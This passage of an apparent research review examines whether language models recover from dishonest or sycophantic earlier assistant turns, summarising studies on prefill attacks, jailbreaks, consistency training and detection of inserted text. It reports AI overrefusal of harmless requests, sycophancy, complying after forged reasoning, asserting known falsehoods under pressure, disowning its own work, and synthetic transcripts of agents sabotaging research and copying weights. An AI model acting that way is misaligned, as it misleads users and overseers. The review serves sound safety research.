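Gemini had little sycophancy to remove, and the gain from activation matching was within the margin of error. Gemma 3 27B had more room to improve, and its rate of resisting the wrong answer rose from 67.8% to about 80% with either activation matching or output matching. Output matching nearly stopped the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but Gemini then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. There were only 105 of those requests, all chosen to look dangerous, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model would handle everyday use. Irpan and colleagues had also left out the usual examples of harmless requests that a model should answer.

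The experiment also shows that recovery turns written by an older model can do harm. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on GPT-3.5's answers to the same sycophancy prompts, Gemini's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it resisted wrong suggestions less often. Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash did no comparable harm in the jailbreak runs. Trainers should probably have the current model write the honest replies to lying histories.

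Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, found a different ranking on five models that reason at length before answering. Each jailbreak run used about 100 pairs of harmful requests and 100 harmless prompts. Both methods blocked most fixed attacks, but activation matching was generally more robust when another model was trained to break the defence. In a test closer to a dishonest prefix, they replaced the defended model's reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had already decided to comply. The model trained by output matching often complied, while the one trained by activation matching kept refusing. Shah and colleagues suggest that activation matching settles the refusal at the start of the assistant's turn, before any reasoning. If that is right, activation matching could also help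 against false text labelled as the assistant's, although they tested only harmful requests.

Using a dishonest history as the misleading addition would extend consistency training. Shah and colleagues came close to this in separate runs on hidden commands, where about a tenth of the 500 attack examples included a forged assistant reply. The forged reply served to make the planted command look like a new request, not to model a habit of lying.

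The nearest test is in the original paper on output matching. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-3.5 only on prompts in which the user suggested an answer, then tested it by putting a wrong answer in the assistant's own turn and asking the model to explain its reasoning. The paper measured how much more often the model sided with the wrong answer than it would unprompted. Training reduced this excess from 33% to 25%. Training on the model's own ordinary answers instead left it at 32%, so the gain was real but small. On the kind of prompt used in training, the excess fell from 23% to 3%. When the prompt contained a wrong example followed by the same question again, it fell from 36% to 10%. The false answers were mistakes on multiple-choice questions, presented one at a time with a note in the prompt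 saying that the answer might be wrong.

In the shop example, the clean prompt would contain the product sheet and the warranty question, and the wrapped prompt would add the two lies before the question. Output matching would teach the model to say that the warranty doesn't cover the screen, but not to mention the battery or the pool, because the clean prompt contains no lies to correct. One way around this is to give the model the full history with an added instruction to check its earlier answers against the sheet, then train it on the resulting reply with the instruction removed from the prompt. Activation matching has a further drawback. If it made the model process the question exactly as though the history were absent, the model might also ignore true information in the history, such as the customer saying that she already owns the phone.

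### True turns and ordinary data

A model that learns to distrust its earlier turns may start to reject true ones. Models already do this when challenged. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, asked five models about 2,500 solvable mathematics problems and then challenged their answers in three ways. The table shows how often each model kept a correct answer.

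| Model | "Are you sure?" or a variant (%) | "Shouldn't it be" a wrong number? (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Phi-4 | 97 to nearly 100 | 97 to nearly 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 64 and 92 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 57 and 61 | 69 |

Mistral kept far more correct answers when the challenge repeated its answer. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model abandoned many correct answers after a bare "Are you sure?", so size alone does not prevent this.

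The firmer models had the opposite fault of keeping their wrong answers. GPT-4o kept 72% to 73% of its wrong answers to solvable problems and corrected only about 5% to 10%, while the DeepSeek model corrected 62% to 70% of its own. An assistant that never backs down would score well on a test of wrongful retraction but leave its mistakes uncorrected. Lachenmaier and colleagues also gave the models problems with no solution, where the right reply is to say so. Even GPT-4o replaced 10% to 14% of those correct replies with wrong ones after a challenge.

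A model that scores well against fixed challenges may still give in to a persistent user. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to play a user who gets the assistant to say it was wrong when it was right. Fixed test conversations from 2024 produced this result at most 1.4% of the time with Llama 3.1 and three Qwen3 models. The trained challenger succeeded between 18% and 52% of the time on the same four models, and up to 58% on a Mistral model. Its success rate was lowest on Qwen3-32B. The test counted admissions of error, so some of those replies may still have kept the right answer.

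These results concern pressure from a user. Whether recovery training adds to the problem depends on the data. If every seeded turn is false, a model can earn full reward by rejecting whatever came before. Li and colleagues avoided this by making half of the first answers true, so that always saying "No, that was wrong" would be right only half the time. Their model remained 96% accurate about its earlier answers, against about 99% for the original, a small drop, at least on easy facts and without an angry user.

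Chua and colleagues used the same principle when they chose the user's suggested answer at random, so that it was sometimes correct. They wanted the model to ignore the suggestion, and a model trained only on wrong suggestions might learn to do the opposite of what users say. After this training, GPT-3.5 abandoned 17% of its correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", down from 50%. Training it on its own ordinary answers instead lowered the rate only to 39%. The training contained no retractions, so these results don't show how recovery turns that correct earlier lies would affect a model.

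The labels on true and false turns have to be accurate. When Li and colleagues reversed 10% of the admissions at random, honesty about hidden objectives spread less. Adding ordinary data seems safer. Training on equal amounts of admission data and general instructions spread honesty just as well and recovered more details of the hidden objectives. Half of Chua and colleagues' training examples were also ordinary instructions. For lying histories, the ordinary data should include long conversations in which the assistant has told the truth and the user asks it to rely on something it said earlier.

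Marking whole turns as true or false may be too crude. In one of Huang and colleagues' conversations, Qwen3-8B correctly said that Novak Djokovic won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open. After two angry messages from the simulated user, it apologised, named Alexander Zverev as the winner and invented a score. Huang and colleagues count this as the retraction of a correct answer. But the first answer also gave the score as 6–3, 6–2, 6–2 instead of 7–5, 6–2, 6–2, and called it Djokovic's third Australian Open title instead of his ninth. A good recovery turn would have kept the winner and corrected the score and the title count. A trainer needs a label for each claim to reward that.

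## Do trained models change course in real sycophantic conversations?

Researchers wrote or generated most of the bad histories in the experiments so far, but Anthropic has also tested its Claude models on real users' conversations with older models. These tests measure sycophancy and the handling of users at risk of suicide or self-harm, not lying itself. The Claude 4.5 models showed little sycophancy in conversations they conducted from the start, but seldom changed course when they took over an older model's conversation.

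### Prefilling with a real conversation

Users of claude.ai share a conversation with Anthropic when they give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For its stress test, Anthropic gives a newer model part of a shared conversation with an older Claude model and grades the newer model's next reply. The older model's replies are all seeded turns, because they appear in the newer model's context as its own. The test is deliberately hard, since Anthropic expects a model to tend to stay consistent with its apparent earlier replies. It measures whether a model can recover from an older model's mistakes, not how often it would make them in a new conversation.

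Real conversations have an advantage over invented ones, but they are not a random sample. Users may press thumbs-up when flattered or thumbs-down when irritated, and most probably press neither.

The table shows the percentage of appropriate replies on the stress tests. It also includes a separate test in which the model handled a conversation about suicide or self-harm from the beginning. A dash means Anthropic gave no figure.

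| Model | Suicide and self-harm, new conversations | Suicide and self-harm, prefilled | Sycophancy, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 86 | 91 | 10 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 78 | 73 | 16.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 37 |
| Opus 4.1 | 56 | 36 | – |

The low sycophancy scores are surprising because the same models did well on sycophancy in new conversations. In an automated audit, one Claude model played out a worrying scenario with the tested model over dozens of exchanges, and another graded the transcript. All three 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy, where lower is better. They also did better than every other leading model Anthropic tested in November 2025 on Petri, its public version of the audit.

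The gap may exist partly because a model in a new conversation writes its own early turns. If those turns are frank, they make later frankness more likely, as Wolf and colleagues' theorem about real conversations would suggest. The stress test replaces the model's early turns with another model's flattery.

The scores also measure different things. A model can do well in the audit by not flattering anyone, but to course-correct it has to depart from what the assistant said before. If the user with the three clumsy poems now asks for a synonym for "moonlight", a plain list of synonyms would neither flatter the user nor correct the assistant's earlier replies.

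### How many conversations needed correcting

The sycophancy conversations were a broad set of older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Anthropic did not select them for bad replies, so some may have contained nothing to correct. If only a tenth of them had needed correcting, a model that corrected all of those would have scored 10%.

Judging by Haiku's score, this can't be the whole explanation. If the three models saw the same conversations, and Haiku's corrections were all justified, at least 37% of the conversations needed correcting. In that case, Opus 4.5 corrected at most 27% of those (10 out of 37), and Sonnet 4.5 at most 45%. The true rates would be lower if Haiku also missed some. Anthropic concluded that all three models had significant room for improvement.

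The 91% for suicide and self-harm and the 10% for sycophancy aren't directly comparable, because the two test sets were built differently. Anthropic says that the sycophancy set differed in not being filtered for inappropriate replies, which implies that the suicide and self-harm set was. Filtering should have made that set harder, yet the scores on it were much higher. This may be because an appropriate reply to someone at risk need not reverse anything the assistant said earlier, and may only have to respond with care and point the person towards help.

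The user's messages probably matter too. A user who mentions suicide gives the model a reason to be careful, regardless of what the assistant said before. In a flattering conversation, as in the insult tests, the user's latest message may be ordinary, and the only sign of trouble is in the assistant's turns.

Opus 4.5 did slightly better on the prefilled conversations about suicide and self-harm than on the new ones, while Opus 4.1 did much worse. The two tests used different conversations, so the differences don't measure the effect of the history. Still, Opus 4.5's 91% is good evidence that a model can respond well after an older model's poor replies, at least on a subject its developer has given a lot of attention.

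### Warmth and pushback

Anthropic explains the sycophancy scores by a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which sometimes felt excessive to users in testing. It then reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, which it thinks is the likely reason for that model's low score. Users need some pushback, such as hearing about misspellings when they ask whether a job application is ready, but they don't need a third objection to a reasonable decision they have already explained twice.

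The trade-off explanation is plausible but hard to test with three models. A size effect would produce the same ranking, because Haiku is the smallest of the three and Opus the largest, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family picked up bad behavior from examples faster. The suicide and self-harm results count somewhat against a size effect, because Opus 4.5 recovered more often than Sonnet 4.5 there. The trade-off fits those results more easily, since warmth and good advice conflict less when someone is in distress.

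A better test would be to train versions of one model to different levels of pushback, then compare them on conversations where the earlier assistant had flattered the user and conversations where its praise was deserved. If the trade-off is real, the versions that make more corrections in the first set would also make more needless objections in the second. Anthropic's figures cover only corrections, so they don't show how many needless objections came with Haiku's higher score.

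### Training on relationship guidance

Anthropic's next study of the problem, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), examined a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, stayed firm when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, including 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they came up much more often than spirituality and so accounted for the most sycophantic conversations.

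In relationship conversations, Claude sometimes agreed that an absent partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, and sometimes helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Across all domains, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

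Pushback was 6 percentage points more common in relationship conversations than in guidance as a whole, and conversations with pushback were 9 points more likely to be sycophantic. If pushback had the same effect in every domain, this would raise the sycophancy rate for relationships by only about half a point, but the actual gap was 16 points. Either pushback has a much larger effect in relationship conversations, or something else accounts for most of the gap, such as hearing only one side of a quarrel. Anthropic suggests that pushback and one-sided accounts together make it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

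To build the training data, the researchers identified how users had pushed Claude into sycophancy. Some criticised its first assessment, and others supplied a lot of one-sided detail. The researchers turned these patterns into synthetic relationship scenarios. For each scenario, the model in training wrote two replies, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

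The grades go to the model's own replies, so it can learn from its own flattery, but only if at least one of the two replies is reasonably frank. The training scenarios reproduce pressure from users, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they included seeded sycophantic assistant turns. The stress test does include such turns, so the new models may have faced a kind of conversation history they hadn't trained on.

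For this stress test, the researchers chose shared conversations about personal guidance in which older models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and also less often across personal guidance as a whole. Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic released only to selected partners, improved on both measures too.

One user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after pushback. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This is close to a good recovery turn because it used true information from the history without adopting the earlier assistant's verdict. In another conversation, a user who wanted praise for their writing eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Sonnet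 4.6 flattered the user, while Mythos Preview declined, saying it had too little information.

### What caused the improvement

The gains in other domains look like transfer from relationship training, but the study can't establish that. Many things change between one Claude model and the next, so some general change might have improved Opus 4.7 in every domain, with the relationship data adding little. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no counterfactual for judging how much the new data contributed. A controlled comparison would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the relationship scenarios and one without.

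The choice of conversations may also favor the newer model. If some of the flattering replies came from Opus 4.6, the test contains situations picked partly because Opus 4.6 failed in them. A new model with the same general tendency to flatter would probably do better on that set, because it would fail in somewhat different situations. Opus 4.6 might also be more likely to continue in its own earlier phrasing. Conversations from models older than both would avoid the problem.

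The grading was also automated, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, and Anthropic staff checked a small subset by hand. Sonnet 4.5 changed course only 16.5% of the time in the earlier stress test. A model may be better at spotting flattery in a transcript than at avoiding it, but a grader from the same family could share some of the tested model's blind spots.

The halving is still direct evidence that Opus 4.7 behaves better than Opus 4.6 after real sycophantic turns. But it can't be combined with the 2025 results to show a trend, because the earlier test counted course corrections in a broad set of conversations and the later one counted sycophantic replies in a selected set.

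### Newer models

Later results suggest that a model can become less sycophantic while becoming more susceptible to a bad history. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more susceptible to prefilling. Sonnet 5 was also slightly more likely to reply in an excessively discouraging or moralizing tone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a measure of susceptibility to prefilling. In about 4,100 sessions, an investigator model probed the tested model in simulated scenarios, sometimes by inserting harmful turns written as if the tested model had produced them. A judge then scored any concerning behavior that followed. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Opus 5 but less so than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The inserted turns were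 harmful in general, not specifically flattering, and some sessions also inserted private reasoning, which commercial users can't do.

Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models, but it did worse than Mythos 5 on warmth and on avoiding a discouraging tone. Sonnet 5 changed in a similar way, which is some independent evidence for the trade-off. The audit counts excessive contrition as sycophancy, along with excessive praise and agreement, so a model that apologised at length for its earlier flattery could still score badly.

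Although Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic, it was more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when a system prompt pressured it to and it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic's reviewers also found that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set in long conversations about harmful subjects.

Newer results on suicide and self-harm come from simulated conversations that start from scratch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model behaved appropriately in 94% of them, compared with 76% for Sonnet 4.6 and 64% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had changed the graders, so Opus 4.6's score doesn't show a decline from Opus 4.5's 86%. Fable 5.1 scored 60% without a system prompt and 94% with claude.ai's system prompt. The 2025 tests on suicide and self-harm also left out the system prompt, so they may understate how well those models behaved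 on claude.ai. These results don't show that instructions would correct flattery as much.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has the best overall scores so far on the automated audit. Those scores combine many kinds of behavior, so a model could achieve them without improving much at recovering from a sycophantic conversation history.

### The missing curve

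The stress tests give a single rate for each model and don't show how that rate changes with the length of the history, so they can't show whether training lowered the starting odds of flattery or weakened the effect of each flattering turn.

Suppose, for illustration, that after five flattering turns an old model flatters the user 40% of the time and a new one 20%. These rates correspond to odds of 0.67 and 0.25. Under the simple Bayesian law, suppose each flattering turn multiplied the old model's odds by 1.3. If training lowered only the starting odds, the new model would flatter the user about 93% of the time after twenty turns in total, close to the old model's 97%. If training instead reduced the multiplier to about 1.07, the rate after twenty turns would be about 40%. A test at five turns alone would give the same result in both cases.

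Researchers could measure how sycophancy changes with conversation length by cutting each conversation at several points and grading the next reply. By the later points, the user would also have supplied more detail and perhaps applied more pressure, so any change might not be due to length alone. The researchers could also replace the assistant's flattering turns with honest ones and keep the user's messages the same. Some of those messages would no longer make sense, such as thanks for praise after the assistant had given frank criticism. Where the messages still fit, the difference between the two versions would show how much of the flattery came from the assistant's earlier turns and how much from the user.

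## Does a model recover from dishonesty, or only notice that the earlier turns are not its own?

A person or another model wrote most of the bad turns in the training and tests so far, including Anthropic's stress tests. A model can do well on such histories either by checking the claims in the earlier turns and correcting the false ones, or by noticing that the turns don't sound like its own and no longer treating them as a guide to its next reply.

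The shop's customer would see the difference only if the model itself had told her that she could swim with the phone. A model that had only learned to discount text it didn't write would build on that lie. In the earlier Bayesian sketch, such a model would still count its own lies as evidence, though no longer those of other authors. A curve measured on seeded turns would be flat whether the model had learned to recover from dishonesty or only to discount other authors' text.

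No published experiment seems to have made this comparison with lies. The nearest evidence concerns harmless preferences, arithmetic and code.

### Detecting inserted text and resisting it

Wang and colleagues studied whether a model can tell its own earlier text from text that someone else has put under its label, an ability they call prefill awareness. Safety training might make a model object to harmful text whoever wrote it, so they used harmless choices, such as one between a ceramic mug and a glass tumbler. They wrote 1,527 questions, each in seven wordings, and for each model kept only the questions on which it made the same choice every time. They kept 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

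The researchers inserted text in three places: the model's reasoning, the opening words of its reply, and a complete earlier turn, after which the user asked for one final answer. The inserted text argued either for or against the model's usual choice. The model counted as resisting if its final answer departed from the inserted position. The researchers then measured detection by asking the model whether any of its earlier content had been inserted. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning.

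The table shows results for Opus 4.5 when the text argued against its usual choice, as percentages of all trials.

| Where the text was inserted | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34 | 11 | 25 |
| Opening of the reply | 35 | 28 | 12 |
| Earlier turn | 9 | 4 | 28 |

Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms about its own unaltered replies. The tests on earlier turns come closest to a dishonest prefix. The figures imply that the model resisted in about a third of these tests, and that in roughly 85% of those cases it then said the inserted turn was its own. The other two thirds were not failures of honesty, because the questions had no right answer and sticking to a stated preference misleads nobody.

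The 9% is a cautious estimate, because Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on earlier turns rose from near chance to about 70% when it could reason first or had read a detailed description of how such text gets inserted. (Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on inserted and on genuine text, so guessing scores 50%.) The researchers asked about authorship after the model had given its final answer, and in half of the detected cases its explanation cited a contradiction between the earlier turn and a later answer. Some of the detection may therefore have resulted from the resistance rather than caused it.

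Detection and resistance also depended on different cues. For Opus 4.5, having another model rephrase the inserted text multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, while reversing the position it argued for multiplied them by only 1.7. Reversing the position multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, while rephrasing the text had little effect. Position was the main influence on resistance in all eight models tested. Style was the main influence on detection in the three Claude models but did not affect detection in Gemini 3 Flash.

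Opus 4.5 wrote the inserted text itself, on instruction, before any rephrasing. When the researchers gave it five of its natural replies to imitate, its detection of inserted earlier turns fell from 9% to 0%, and resistance fell by less. Trainers who write seeded turns could use the same technique to make them harder to spot.

Another test used 331 questions about ethics and how an AI should behave. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. One inserted turn condemned someone for waking a niece for school. Opus 4.5 replied that waking her was perfectly acceptable and that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree." It accepted the turn as its own but still corrected it, as the shop's customer needs a model to do.

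These results count against the idea that models recover mainly because they explicitly recognize text they didn't write, but they don't rule out an influence that models don't report. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that assistant models predict the next token more confidently after reading their own text than after reading another model's. The gap was near zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reported that its reply had been prefilled, the report relied on a separate internal mechanism. A model can therefore say it wrote a text and still process that text differently from its own. G. and Lindsey did not test whether this difference changes how honest the next reply is. If it does, experiments on larger models will be more affected.

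### The 88% figure and its missing control

Wang and colleagues also tested much worse histories, though the misconduct was broader than lying. They used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent sabotaged research, copied out a model's weights or accessed data without permission. They cut each transcript late in the misconduct, let the tested model continue, and asked whether the earlier messages were its own. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

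That answer was correct every time, but the figure can't show how well the model recognises its own work. A model that recognises text it didn't write would get the same score as one that disowns all bad behaviour. Telling the two apart would have required transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had itself behaved this badly, which are hard to obtain.

This risk appeared in another of their tests. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" about almost all of the other models' work, but also about most of its own successful work. A test that used only other models' transcripts would have rated it excellent at recognizing work that was not its own.

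Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, were more likely to say they had written a software solution if it had succeeded. When shown a successful fix written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini said, "I remember the whole thinking process." If the same tendency extends to honesty, a model will disown lies more readily than true statements, including lies it told. Researchers could then mistake its refusal to admit lying for an ability to detect turns it didn't write.

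Stray formatting can also reveal to a model that it didn't write the earlier turns. The testing software had attached tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages, and these tags were visible to the tested model but not to a person reading the transcript on screen. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as its reason for answering "not me", and removing them changed its attribution rate on ordinary chats by 24 percentage points.

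When Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models only to continue, fewer than 1% of each model's continuations mentioned tampering. A low rate of unprompted complaints is therefore no evidence that a model believes it wrote the seeded turns.

### Mistakes the model made itself

The most direct warning for recovery training comes from Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They fine-tuned three small models on worked arithmetic and Sudoku solutions, a fifth of which contained inserted errors. Each error was followed by an admission of the mistake and then the correct step. The loss covered the admission and the correction but not the error, so the data had the same structure as a seeded turn followed by a recovery turn.

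They then cut solutions off just after the first error and let the trained model continue. Some errors were inserted, and others arose naturally in a sibling model fine-tuned only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised (%) | Natural errors recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100 | 78 |

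Even in the last case, the share of errors that the model went on to correct fell from 99% to 40%.

Unfamiliar wording can't explain much of this, at least for multiplication. Wu and colleagues sampled 10,000 errors from the program that produced the inserted ones and found exact copies of at least 95% of the natural errors among them. A more likely explanation is where the errors occur. Inserted errors are placed at random, mostly on steps the model would have got right, while natural errors occur where a model of that kind tends to go wrong. After admitting a mistake, the trained models often repeated it.

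A model that lies has the truth available, unlike one that miscalculates, so the gap might be smaller for lies. But natural lies probably cluster too, in conversations where something makes lying more likely, such as a customer who badly wants to hear that the phone is waterproof. That influence is still there when the model answers the next question. An inserted lie can appear in a conversation without any such influence, and recovering from it may be much easier.

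Labelling text as the assistant's affects how a model treats it, whoever wrote the text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors, mostly in mathematics, either in the user's message or in the assistant's reply. Across 14 open models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the assistant's reply. The models were failing to correct errors under their own label that they could correct in the user's message, rather than rejecting them as foreign. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the accuracy gap by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% without any training.

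Moving an error into the user's message helped much less when models had made the error naturally. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had missed in their own output. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the rest, whereas they would have that knowledge in the case of lies.

A model's own authorship can add to the effect of the label. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code patches and checked the ratings against software tests. They scored how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. When an earlier assistant turn contained a patch written by another model, the score was 0.99. When the rating model had written the patch itself, the score fell to 0.92, mainly because it rated its own broken patches too highly. The score for those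 same patches was 0.99 when they appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, so the patches were not inherently harder to judge. Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found a similar tendency to keep earlier answers. Gemma 3 12B answered questions about the latitudes of cities, then received advice and gave a final answer. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when its first answer was visible.

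One earlier result is some evidence against the idea that a model only notices that the earlier turns are not its own. After self-report fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 admitted hidden objectives slightly more reliably in its own transcripts than in the original model's. But unlike most recovery training, that method also trains the model to give the false answers.

Tests with inserted turns probably overstate how well a model would recover from its own lies. How much they overstate it is unknown, because the largest differences come from models of about a billion parameters doing puzzles.

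### A test that would tell the two apart

A sound test would cross two factors, who wrote the history and whether it was honest. The two kinds of model would then behave differently:

| History | A model that checks the claims | A model that rejects foreign text |
|---|---|---|
| Its own lies | Corrects them | Builds on them |
| Another model's lies | Corrects them | Rejects them |
| Its own true statements | Relies on them | Relies on them |
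| Another model's true statements | Relies on them | Rejects them |

The first and last rows separate the two, and most existing tests include neither.

The hard part is getting a mostly honest model to write a long run of lies. If it lies in 1% of its replies and each reply is independent, five lies in a row will turn up about once in 10 billion conversations. Researchers could instead sample many replies at each turn and keep one that lies, which would take about 500 samples for five turns. The model would then have written the lies itself, without being told to deceive. But these replies would be unusual for that model, so the honest histories should use replies that are about as improbable. Otherwise the model might react to the odd phrasing instead of the lies.

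The honest and dishonest histories should also match in length and in the user's messages. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show how to do this for task performance in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They replayed models' own conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier assistant turn with "Acknowledged." In 264 conversations, this raised the final score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating the word to match each turn's original length raised it by 0.068, so the gain didn't come from a shorter context. They also replaced one turn at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong, and in 63.7% of them at least one replacement improved the result. Researchers could use the same method to find which lie in a history most reduces the model's later honesty.

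Researchers should report detection separately from recovery. They should ask the model whether it wrote the earlier turns in a separate copy of the conversation, before it has replied, because otherwise it can infer from its own change in behavior that something was wrong with those turns. They should also check the raw text sent to the model for stray tags.

Tests of agents also need an environment that reflects what the agent actually did. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that the experiments on self-conditioning injected errors into the history but gave the agent no environment to act on. If an agent has falsely told a customer that it issued a refund, the test should include an account in which the refund is missing. The agent can then recover fully only by admitting the lie and dealing with the refund.

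## Do the gains transfer to forms of dishonest history the model was not trained on?

A developer can't train a model on every dishonest history its context will contain. Suppose all the training histories contain lies about phones, under the real assistant tags, in conversations of at most ten turns. The model's context may later contain lies about car insurance (a new topic), a long run of flattery (another form of dishonesty), false statements in a tool's output (another format or role), or a hundred lies instead of ten (a longer history). Training could help with one of these and not the others.

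No published study appears to have trained a model on one form of dishonest history and tested it on the other forms at several lengths. The partial evidence comes mostly from studies of harmful requests, bad advice and multiple-choice mistakes.

### New topics

The evidence for transfer is strongest for new topics. It comes from Ackerman and Panickssery's tests on held-out collections of harmful requests and, less certainly, from the newer Claude models' gains outside relationship guidance.

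Attack results give some idea of how varied the training topics need to be. When the attacks described earlier asked for help with deception, varied examples from other categories worked, but examples of discrimination alone failed. Anil and colleagues repeated the test of varied examples with each of their four categories as the target. In most categories, using examples from outside the target category made the attack less effective, but the attack still improved steadily as they added shots.

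If training also generalises further from varied examples than from narrow ones, recovery turns that follow lies about phones might teach the model only a rule about phones, and a trainer should spread the seeded lies over many subjects. This is only an analogy, because a model may generalise differently from a prompt than from changes to its weights. The narrow attack may also have failed because a run of essays is a poor way to get instructions. In the samples that Anil and colleagues print, the discrimination answer is a short essay defending a prejudice, while the answers in the other categories are numbered instructions.

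A training experiment gives more direct evidence that variety helps. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to ignore a user's suggested answer, using 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, a negated version and several positions in the prompt. This cut the model's susceptibility to eight other kinds of misleading prompt by 37% on average, compared with 20% when they used a single wording.

### Other kinds of misleading history

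Chua and colleagues' average combines very different results. The excess of wrong answers fell by more than two thirds for the wrong example mentioned earlier, but only from 67% to 59% when the prompt contained a flawed argument for a wrong option. When the model had to choose between two pieces of text, training did not make it less likely to change its choice when their order was switched. Some of the average gain came from fine-tuning in general. Across the eight kinds, the rate fell from 43% to 27%, but training the model on its own ordinary answers alone lowered it to 38%.

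In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran a more systematic test on two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They use "cue" to mean a hint that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it. They trained each model on 1,213 multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested an answer, then tested it on new questions with the same cue and with five others, including a planted earlier answer and worked examples with wrong labels.

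The comparison covered four training methods. Output matching and activation matching are described earlier. Attention matching trains the model to attend to the question in the same way with and without the cue. Rate matching uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it.

All four methods made both models less likely to follow the kind of wrong suggestion used in training. On Gemma, output matching and rate matching removed at least three quarters of the suggestion's effect, and the other two methods removed about half. Transfer to the five new cues was weaker. Rate matching transferred best on both models, but on Gemma this was partly an artefact, because the trained model answered D on 54% of questions without any cue, which makes it look resistant to cues that point to other answers. On Llama, rate matching kept a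 clear lead after a correction for this bias, while output matching barely changed how often the model followed the new cues.

That last result is much worse than the GPT-3.5 result, although both used output matching. Chua and colleagues used about eight times as many training prompts as Gupta and colleagues, included written reasoning in half of them, and varied the position of the cue, which Gupta and colleagues always put before the question. The models also differ, so the two studies don't show which of these differences mattered.

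A low error rate on a new cue can also mean that the model has learned to ignore suggestions, including correct ones. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly on its own and had the user suggest either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the drop was about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones. This is not very surprising, because a model can satisfy the objective of any of the four methods by ignoring the cue, but nobody had measured the size of the drop for all four.

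Any test of transfer needs histories that include true turns, because a model trained in this way might score well on lies, flattery and fabrications by ignoring all of the assistant's earlier turns. In the shop example, such a model would stop building on the lie about the battery, but it would also stop relying on the true statement that the box includes a charger.

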